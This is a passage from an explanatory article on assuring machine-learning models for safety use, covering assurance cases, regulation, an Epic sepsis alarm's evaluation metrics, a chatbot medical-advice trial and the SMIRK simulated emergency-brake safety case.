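# Assuring machine-learning models: performance, robustness, reusability and interpretability, and the open challenges of each

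## What a safety-relevant model must be shown to be

Machine learning makes software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a program that recognises road signs, an engineer collects many labelled photographs of signs and runs a procedure that extracts a model from them. The model is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a new photograph, and returns an output, such as the name of a sign. A wrong output in a hospital or a moving car can injure someone, so before a model is used there, somebody has to produce evidence that it is safe enough for its intended use. Engineers call this work assurance.

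Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021) reviewed methods for assuring machine-learning models in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, which they describe as the first survey of its kind. They wrote that a trained model should be performant, robust, reusable and interpretable, and listed ten open problems that make these properties hard to demonstrate.

### Training, validation and testing

A model contains adjustable numbers called parameters. A neural network, the type of model behind most recent progress in the field, may have billions of them. For each training example, a loss function L measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce this loss. If f_θ is the model with parameters θ, and the data are n inputs x_i with correct answers y_i, training looks for the θ that minimises the average loss, (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i).

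A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will work well on new ones, because a flexible model can fit accidental features of the training examples. Engineers call this overfitting, and they hold back some data to detect it. They use a validation set to compare versions of the model during development and to choose the hyperparameters, which are settings of the training procedure, such as how long it runs. (In software engineering, "validation" means an independent check that a system meets its users' needs.) When data are scarce, engineers can make fuller use of them with k-fold cross-validation. They split the training data into k parts and train k times, each time leaving out a different part and measuring the error on it. They then average the k errors.

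Each choice developers make using the validation set fits the model slightly to that set, so its scores there overstate its performance. A test set not used for those choices gives a fairer estimate. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues add another data set for safety-related work. A separate assurance team assembles it, looks for difficult and rare cases to include, and keeps it from the developers until the model is final.

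Ashmore and colleagues divide a model's error into three parts: bias, which comes from simplifying assumptions that make learning easier; variance, which is how much the output would change if the training data had been different; and a remainder that no method can remove. A more awkward problem for assurance is that the training, validation and test sets often come from the same collection of data. A good test score then supports conclusions only about inputs like those in the collection, and a camera in another country or an unusually hard winter may produce different ones. This difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

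### Why there is no specification to check line by line

In conventional safety-critical software, engineers break a requirement on the whole system into requirements on its parts until a reviewer can trace each piece of code to the requirement it serves. Testers can also measure coverage, the share of the program's statements or branches that their tests have run. Neither practice works well for machine-learning models. In a road-sign model, the requirement to recognise stop signs is expressed in the labelled photographs rather than in any line of code. The code that runs the model is the same arithmetic repeated many times. Tests can exercise every branch of it and, as Ashmore and colleagues point out, reveal little if anything about how the trained model behaves.

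Putting requirements into data also leaves gaps that a written specification might have exposed. The survey gives the example of a person walking astride a bicycle, who could be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist, and notes that the distinction may not matter in one application but may be critical in another. If nobody decides which label to use, each person who labels the photographs will decide for themselves, and the model's only specification will be the resulting mix of labels.

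The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) also warned Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that learned behaviour may be hard to describe fully through conventional development, which passes requirements down from system to component. The difficulty is greater with generative models, because developers train them on a low-level objective, such as predicting the next token (a word or part of one), and discover their capabilities afterwards, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

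### Assurance cases

Without a specification to check against, the evidence that a model is safe has to come from several sources, including the data, the record of how the engineers trained the model, and the tests. In safety engineering, an assurance case, also called a safety case, connects such evidence to the conclusion. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and industries including aerospace, carmaking and healthcare now use it.

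An assurance case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Picardi and colleagues give the example of a component that must identify medical conditions from scans made in UK hospitals. The training data ought to cover the equipment those hospitals have, so the engineers require scans from all four models of MRI machine in use there. The evidence is a training set that contains scans from all four. This argument can still fail, for example if the fourth model contributed only ten scans or if the hospitals have since bought a fifth. Writing the case down makes it easier to see where such problems could arise.

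Picardi and colleagues use the survey's properties as headings for the part of the argument that concerns the model. The top claim in their pattern is that the model satisfies its safety requirements in a defined operating context, and this claim supports a larger one about the whole system. A model can pass all its own tests and still leave the system unsafe, for example if the engineers derived the wrong requirements for it. York researchers later developed this approach into the AMLAS method.

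Since 2024, some have also advocated safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, citing the method's record in safety-critical industries. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at York, object that these cases argue mostly from tests on a finished model. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because test aircraft didn't crash.

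### The lifecycle and the four properties

Answering the objection requires evidence from the whole life of a system, and the survey's four-stage lifecycle is one way to organise it. In data management, engineers collect and label data, add synthetic samples where real ones would be too expensive or dangerous to obtain, and analyse the resulting dataset for gaps. In model learning, they choose a type of model, set the hyperparameters and run the training, sometimes starting from all or part of an existing model (transfer learning). In model verification, they check the trained model against its requirements with tests and sometimes with formal verification, a mathematical proof that the model satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. If the model fails, they return to data management or model learning, and may do so several times. In model deployment, they integrate the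 model into the larger system, monitor it and update it.

Ashmore and colleagues set out the properties that each stage's products should have, which they call desiderata. Data, for instance, should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The desiderata for model learning apply to the trained model, which should be performant, robust, reusable and interpretable.

A model is performant if it does well on quantitative measures when it operates inside its intended system. Some of these measures are standard in machine learning, such as accuracy (the share of outputs that are correct) and mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and true values). Others reflect the surrounding system and its environment, and these are easily overlooked. The authors complain that people over-report simple scores because they are so easy to produce, without saying how they relate to the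 intended use.

Robustness concerns inputs that differ from the training data. The survey's examples are flooded roads, where the environment has changed, and a failed sensor, where the system has changed. Machine-learning researchers often use the word in a weaker sense, to mean that a model copes with data it has not seen, even if those data closely resemble the training set. For assurance, it helps to ask where an unfamiliar input comes from, because the evidence depends on the source. A fly on the camera lens is part of ordinary operation, a cracked lens is a failure elsewhere in the system, and an image that someone has altered to cause an error is an attack. Engineers can easily photograph a road through a dirty lens, but for many failures they will have to synthesise the images and show that they are realistic.

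A reusable model, or part of one, can serve in a system it was not designed for. A network trained to recognise faces for a login system may contain features that also help to detect fatigue in a machine operator. This works because the early layers of an image network typically pick out general features such as eyes and noses, and the later layers combine them into an answer. Engineers can save much computation by keeping the early layers and training only new later ones, but any fault in the layers they keep carries over to the new model.

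Interpretability is the extent to which a model can produce material that helps people analyse its output. The survey's example is a decision tree, which reaches its output through a sequence of explicit questions about the input. If a tree triggers the handover of a vehicle to its human operator, those questions and their answers can be used to explain why. A large neural network has no such readable sequence. An explanation of a single output is called local. A global explanation covers how the model behaves over all the inputs it may receive, and is much harder to get.

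Picardi and colleagues consider performance, robustness and interpretability the properties most relevant to safety, and leave reusability out of their example argument. That seems reasonable when a team trains a model from scratch, but less so when the team starts from somebody else's network, because the safety argument then depends on work that the team did not do and may be unable to inspect.

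### The ten open challenges

The survey lists ten problems for the model-learning stage, each under the property it most affects.

| Property | The survey's wording | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Performant | ML01: Selecting measures which represent operational context | Choosing scores that reflect what matters where the model will work |
| Performant | ML02: Multi-objective performance evaluation at run-time | Balancing conflicting goals while the system runs, instead of fixing the balance during training |
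| Performant | ML03: Using operational context to inform hyperparameter-tuning strategies | Letting the conditions of use guide the choice of training settings |
| Performant | ML04: Understanding the impact of hyperparameters on model performance | Knowing how each training setting changes what the finished model does |
| Robust | ML05: Decoupling the effects of perturbations in the input space | Telling apart the effects of disturbances that arrive together, such as rain, glare and blur |
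| Robust | ML06: Inferring contextual robustness from evaluation metrics | Working out from test scores how a model will cope with changes that really occur in use |
| Reusable | ML07: Identifying similarity in operational contexts | Judging whether two settings are alike enough for one model to serve in both |
| Reusable | ML08: Ensuring existing models are free from faults | Making sure that a model from elsewhere brings no hidden defects |
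| Interpretable | ML09: Global methods for interpretability in complex models | Explaining how a complex model behaves as a whole, in terms its users can follow |
| Interpretable | ML10: Inferring global model properties from local cases | Drawing sound general conclusions from explanations of single outputs |

Five of the ten (ML01, ML03, ML05, ML06 and ML07) depend on the operational context, meaning the conditions, users and surrounding system in which the model will work. A score on a data set by itself contains little information about this context. An accuracy of 95% might be excellent for sorting holiday photographs but useless for detecting a disease that 2% of patients have, because a model that always answers "healthy" would be 98% accurate.

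Most of the methods that Ashmore and colleagues list for model learning support performance and robustness. Only a few support reuse or interpretability, and these typically restrict the types of model an engineer can choose. They attribute the imbalance to how new the research on reuse and interpretability is, since the need for both became pressing only with the rise of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers).

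They declined to rank the ten challenges, saying that their importance depends on the context of use. The introduction to the first version of the survey, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), does not include this statement. Declining to rank them is sensible, but it leaves readers to do the ranking themselves. A hospital that buys a finished product will never tune a hyperparameter, so ML03 and ML04 affect it only through the vendor's earlier choices. The hospital has a far more urgent need to know whether it resembles the hospitals where the vendor tested the product (ML07).

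Such a buyer depends on post-hoc methods, meaning methods applied after training. The survey uses the term for interpretability techniques, such as explaining a model's output in ordinary language or by pointing to similar examples. The sections that follow use it more widely, for any method used to test, correct, monitor or explain a trained model. Examples include changing the threshold at which an alarm sounds and out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data so that the system can reject the model's output on them. Many of these methods need neither the original training data nor the means to retrain. However, an assurance case that rests on post-hoc evidence alone does not cover how the developers built the model, which is the same objection that Feakins and colleagues raise against frontier safety cases.

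### What regulators require

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires several of the same properties of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 15 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*), these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently in both throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics behind them, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for those who deploy them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 15 sets no figure for an "appropriate" level, and a duty to declare a metric is weaker than a duty to choose the right one, so the law leaves ML01 largely open. The legal analysis *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence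 Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies shortcomings in the robustness provisions.

None of these requirements applies yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice on the EU diplomatic service's website. Technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems ran late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

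The Act's high-risk requirements reach aviation through the sector's own rules. The European Commission must take them into account when it writes rules for AI safety components under the EU's aviation regulation, and EASA is preparing the detail. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, with specifications for trustworthy AI. It told the trade press (Halldale, *Navigating the Runway*) that a second notice would link these specifications to existing aviation regulations. On 3 June 2026, it released a draft third issue of its concept paper on AI, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says the draft extends earlier guidance to further techniques, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and to advanced automation where the human user may be remote or absent.

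EASA asks for evidence, including robustness testing, that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. Explanations should suit the safety and operational context. The amount of evidence needed depends on how much people rely on the system. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but if they go unchecked into a safety-related activity, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. The four themes of EASA's framework are AI assurance, transparency and explainability, human oversight, and ethics; reuse is not among them.

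## A hospital sepsis alarm: choosing measures that fit the use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. About one in three people who die in US hospitals had sepsis. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise while it is developing, so many hospitals run software that scans patient records and raises an alarm. One of the most widely used alarms is the Epic Sepsis Model from Epic Systems, a vendor used by 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Researchers have evaluated the model repeatedly, with results ranging from good to no better than chance, depending on what they counted. This makes it a good case for ML01, the problem of choosing measures that represent the operational context.

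Epic released the first version in 2018. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each item from the patient's record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The items include antibiotics the patient has received. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and its information sheet gave an area under the ROC curve (explained below) of 0.76 to 0.83.

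### Counting the alarms

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model at Michigan Medicine, a hospital system that had supplied none of Epic's development data. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model produced a new score every 15 minutes, and the study counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert, which was within Epic's recommended threshold range of 5 to 8.

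Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospitalisations. The model raised alerts in 6,971 and missed 1,709 of the septic patients. These four counts are enough to fill in a confusion matrix, a table that compares a model's outputs with the truth. The model raised alerts for 2,552 − 1,709 = 843 septic patients, so the other 6,971 − 843 = 6,128 alerts were false. That leaves 29,775 hospitalisations with neither sepsis nor an alert.

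| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Four standard measures follow from the table:

- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of septic patients who triggered an alert: 843 / 2,552 = 33%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who triggered none: 29,775 / 35,903 = 83%.
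- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were right: 843 / 6,971 = 12%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of patients without an alert who did not have sepsis: 29,775 / 31,484 = 95%.

The last figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because 93% of all the hospitalisations were free of sepsis. A nurse therefore learned almost nothing from the absence of an alert. An alert was slightly more informative, raising the chance of sepsis from about 7% to 12%, but staff would still have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

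### What the area under the curve leaves out

All four measures depend on the threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off at every threshold, from one so high that nobody triggers an alert down to one so low that everybody does. It plots sensitivity against the share of patients without sepsis who trigger an alert. At the Michigan threshold of 6, sensitivity is 33% and that share is 17%. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen septic patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis. An area of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. Wong and colleagues measured an area of 0.63.

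MedCity News (2021) reported this result as the model "only classifying patients correctly 63% of the time", which is a different quantity. At the threshold of 6, the model classified 80% of the hospitalisations correctly, while software that never raised an alarm would have classified 93% correctly.

The area under the ROC curve has the advantage of not requiring a threshold. But it compares patients in pairs, one with sepsis and one without, so it doesn't reflect how common sepsis is, which affects the workload. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied the second version of Epic's model, released in 2022. The area was 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet with the threshold set to catch 60% of septic patients at each site, only 20% of the alerts in Cleveland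 were right, compared with 26% in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

Researchers also usually leave out timing. They reduce each hospital stay to its highest score before sepsis began, so an alert counts as a success whether it came twenty minutes or four days ahead. When Wong and colleagues (2021) looked only at the next four hours, they found that staff would have to follow up 109 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in that time, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

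Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, showed how much this choice matters by scoring the second version in two ways on the same 31,951 hospitalisations. Counting each stay once, they got an area under the curve of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed a recent high score within eight hours, the area fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Part of the gap arises because the usual method treats the two groups of patients unequally. It uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset for septic patients but the highest of the entire stay for everyone else, and patients without sepsis tend to go home sooner, which gives them fewer chances to trigger a false alarm. Many hospitals also silence repeat alerts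 for some hours after each one. With a simulated eight-hour silence, the area dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later, useful ones.

### Whether the staff already knew

An alarm is most useful when it tells clinicians something they have not yet noticed. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the first version did this, using records of 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as a sign that staff already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the septic hospitalisations, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

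The researchers then calculated the area three times, each time with an earlier cut-off for the scores. With every score up to discharge, it was 0.87. With only the scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, it was 0.62, close to the earlier Michigan result. With only the scores from before the first sign of treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Some of this last drop may come from the shorter record, since fewer orders were on file by then. But the most likely explanation is that the model's scores partly reflected what clinicians already suspected. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suggested as much in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A doctor who is worried about a patient orders a blood culture, and a model that uses the order as an input will then give a high score.

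The 2021 study also has a more direct measure of the alarm's added value. Of the 843 septic patients with an alert, 183 had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset, so the alarm might have changed their treatment. The alarm would have flagged about a fifth of the patients whom clinicians treated late. According to Healthcare Innovation, 60% of the 1,709 patients without an alert still received timely antibiotics, so about 680 did not, which brings the total treated late to roughly 870. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich described the 183 as 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed, which understates the alarm's contribution, because 7% is their share of all the septic patients. Staff would have had to respond to 6,971 alerts to reach those 183 patients, or 38 alerts for each.

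Epic cited the same number in the model's defence. In a statement printed in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, the company said that clinicians recognise many septic patients by themselves and that the model's purpose is to find the harder cases. It said that in real-time use the model "would likely have identified 183 patients who otherwise might have been missed". Both readings of the number are correct. Which matters more depends on how much 38 alerts burden a ward, and no measure of accuracy includes that burden.

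### Two definitions of sepsis

Epic also objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about false alarms, but not to the one about missed cases, because raising the threshold can only reduce sensitivity from 33%. It also wouldn't change the area under the curve of 0.63, which already covers every threshold. There was little else to tune. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the first version had fixed weights.

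A better explanation for the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures is that the two sides were predicting different things. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, told the University of Michigan that Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and had set the time of onset as when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Wong and colleagues (2021) instead used clinical criteria, counting patients as septic if they met the surveillance definition of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if they had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. Singh called Epic's analysis imprecise in its definition and not clinically meaningful, but did not call it wrong.

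*Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* compared the diagnosis codes for 10,334 cases in ten German hospitals with what reviewers found in the patients' charts. A sepsis code was correct 77% to 86% of the time, depending on the definition, but the codes picked up only 27% to 38% of the true cases. In individual hospitals, that share ranged from 11% to 59%. Under-coding was especially common where doctors had not written the word "sepsis" in the chart. The figures may differ in the United States, where billing works differently, but under-coding is bad for an alarm because a model trained on codes learns to treat the missed cases, including many that nobody had named as sepsis, as healthy.

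### How the models measure up now

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled the areas under the curve from published outside tests of five Epic tools and compared them with Epic's own figures.

| Epic tool | Pooled area in outside studies | Area reported by Epic |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 0.79 | 0.80 |
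| Sepsis Model | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned Readmission Model | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Risk of Patient No-Show | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The sepsis figure comes from three studies covering 922,754 patients, including the Michigan one. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, does not overlap with Epic's range. But results at single sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the review attributes almost all of that spread to real differences between sites, so the average may not describe any particular hospital well. The review also has the limitation discussed above, because it excluded papers that did not report an area under the curve and papers about what happened to patients after a hospital began using a tool. It is a careful summary of how well the models rank patients, but it provides little evidence about whether they help.

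Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. This is fair, and the second sepsis model is plainly better. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition, instead of billing codes. Wong, Currey and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters in four health systems, with a model tuned to each site, and found an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. More important, the new model's area was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they used only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

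At thresholds that caught 60% of septic patients, between 74% and 87% of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. The 60% figure also leaves out patients who became septic before the model could give a reliable score, which it cannot do in the first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all septic patients, and counting them as missed lowers the share caught to about 42%. Because the alarms were live, they may also have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that Sepsis-3 uses to define a case, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The authors checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed.

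### Correcting a finished model

A hospital that has bought such a model can't retrain it from scratch, but it can adjust how it uses the scores, for example by recalibrating them. A model is well calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about ten develop sepsis. Wong and colleagues (2021) found the first version poorly calibrated. To correct this, a hospital can use past scores and outcomes to fit a function that converts each score into the risk observed among its own patients. Clinicians can then take the numbers literally. But recalibration doesn't change the ROC curve as long as the function keeps the patients in the same order.

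Moving the threshold also leaves the curve unchanged and only selects another point on it. Aquino, writing in the trade magazine *CAP Today*, cites an Epic report that put the positive predictive value at 16% with a threshold of 4 and at 50% with a threshold of 40. The higher threshold misses more cases, so to choose between them, a hospital has to decide how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

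Cost curves, which Ashmore and colleagues recommend, show a model's expected cost for every combination of prevalence and relative cost. The Michigan counts give these costs at one prevalence. If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed case costs C, using the alarm costs 1,709 × C + 6,128, having no alarm costs 2,552 × C, and examining every patient costs 35,903. The alarm costs least only if C is between about 7.3 and 17.4. Below that range the hospital would do better to switch it off, and above it, to examine every patient.

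Net benefit expresses the same trade-off as a single number. It starts from a threshold probability, p, the risk of sepsis at which a clinician would be undecided about whether to examine a patient. With TP true alerts and FP false ones among N patients,

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p).

The fraction p/(1 − p) converts false alarms into the same unit as detected cases. In Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh described the first version's score as the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours, so an alert threshold of 6 suggests p = 0.06. Each false alarm then counts as 0.06/0.94, or about 0.064 of a detected case. The calculation is 843/38,455 − (6,128/38,455) × 0.064 = 0.0219 − 0.0102 = 0.0117. That is equivalent to finding about 12 septic patients per 1,000 hospitalisations with no false alarms. Examining everyone would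 score 0.0068 and having no alarm would score 0, so by this measure the much-criticised model was worth using.

However, the calculation counts all 843 detections as benefits, including 660 patients who received timely antibiotics. If only the other 183 count, and the alerts for the 660 do no harm, net benefit becomes 183/38,455 − 0.0102 = −0.0054. On this view the hospital would do better without the alarm, unless it considers a late-treated case more than 33 times as bad as a false alarm. This could understate the alarm's value, because Epic says that some of the "false" alerts concern patients who are deteriorating for other reasons, and staff might want to know about them. It could also overstate it, because nobody knows whether all 183 would have been treated sooner. But net benefit went from positive to negative only because of a decision about what to count. I would ask the clinicians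 to make that decision before anyone calculates an area under the curve.

### Chatbots and the people who use them

The same gap between a model's score and its usefulness appears in language models, which now score nearly perfectly on medical licensing exams. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial to test whether such models help ordinary people decide what to do about an illness. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a sensible answer might mention. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally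 would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better than these users, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, and their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

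| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one while talking to a user | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The middle column helps to show where the losses occurred. Some occurred because the models never received all the relevant information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out important information, and in only seven of those did the user add more symptoms later. The rest occurred after the model had mentioned a correct answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very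 similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones. This favours long answers, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The course of action is a fairer comparison and probably matters more to a patient. The gap there is smaller, mainly because the models alone were not very good at it either, which the 94.9% figure does not show.

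The trial ran from August to October 2024, and far stronger models have since replaced all three. The newer models may ask better questions and give more consistent advice. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them will do better. The participants were also imagining an illness, so they did not feel the fear or pain of a real one.

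Trials with people are slow and expensive, so the researchers checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted the result. They picked 236 exam questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a standard benchmark. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants, and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

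## A simulated emergency brake: when one requirement works against another

An automatic emergency brake makes the same two kinds of error as a hospital's sepsis alarm. The hospital can change the alarm's threshold, and a nurse checks the patient before anyone acts on an alert, but the brake acts before anyone can check. The car may hit a pedestrian if the brake misses them, or be hit from behind if it brakes for nothing. Reducing one error usually increases the other, and which one matters more can change within seconds, for example when a lorry pulls up close behind. This is an example of ML02, the problem of balancing conflicting goals at run time.

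SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency brake that Swedish research institutes and companies built to find out what a complete safety case for a machine-learning component involves. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the whole case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* and also released the code and 185 GB of images. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. Its radar detects objects ahead and estimates the time to a collision. When that time falls below four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5 searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one and the detection passes two further checks, the car brakes at full power.

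A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the written specification of the conditions in which it is meant to operate. The developers kept the ODD as small as they could. It covers single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

### The six stages of AMLAS

SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, the York method. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages.

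1. **Scoping.** Engineers describe the system, its surroundings and the component's role, and decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must satisfy. SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
2. **Requirements.** They translate those requirements into quantities that someone can measure on a model, covering at least performance and robustness.
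3. **Data.** They specify what the data must contain and produce separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. The simulator offered SMIRK's team eight human figures. They used three for development, two for internal tests and three for verification, so the verification images showed people on whom nobody had trained the model.
4. **Learning.** Developers train candidate models, log the reasons for their choices and test the candidates on the internal data.
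5. **Verification.** People who did not develop the model test it on the verification data and, where they can, prove properties of it formally. SMIRK's verifiers came from a different company than its lead developers. They relied on tests, because formal methods are less mature for networks as complex as YOLOv5.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers put the model into the system, test the whole, and plan responses to the errors they expect.

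At the end of each stage, the engineers fill in a template with their evidence to produce one part of the safety argument. The full process yields 34 documents, data sets and other items, and a bad result at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. Borg and colleagues believe they were the first people other than AMLAS's authors to apply it in full, although those authors held a workshop for them.

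### From two hazards to numbered requirements

The second stage is difficult because nobody can measure risk directly on a model. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less serious than misreading it as 70, though each is one error in an accuracy score. They also warn that a model developed to satisfy a single measure may meet its acceptance criteria and still behave in unintended ways.

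SMIRK's team identified two hazards in a hazard analysis workshop. They rated a missed pedestrian as very severe, but noted that the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking, meaning braking when no pedestrian is in danger, as slightly less severe but much harder to control, since the driver has no chance to counteract it. Each hazard corresponds to half of the top requirement. The component must identify pedestrians (the "if") and reject objects that do not resemble its training data (the "only if").

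The team then wrote six performance requirements:

- Requirement 1: identify pedestrians within 80 m with an accuracy of 93%.
- Requirement 2: miss no more than 7% within 50 m.
- Requirement 3: produce false positives in no more than 0.1% of images within 80 m.
- Requirement 4: in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, miss a pedestrian within 80 m in no more than one image.
- Requirement 5: locate pedestrians within 80 m to within 50 cm.
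- Requirement 6: process at least ten images per second.

Four robustness requirements add that the component must work throughout the ODD, and for upright pedestrians of any pose, size and appearance.

The limit on false positives is 70 times stricter than the limit on misses. This difference fits the hazard ratings, but the team did not calculate it from them. They adapted most of the requirements from an earlier pedestrian-detection project, and took the 93% from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) outlines a sounder way to set such a number, using stop signs as an example. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then use the number of signs on the route, the camera's frame rate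 and the car's stopping distance to calculate the share of images in which the detector must find the sign. SMIRK's case does not derive its error limits from an acceptable number of accidents, so meeting them is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

### How the autoencoder rejects an input

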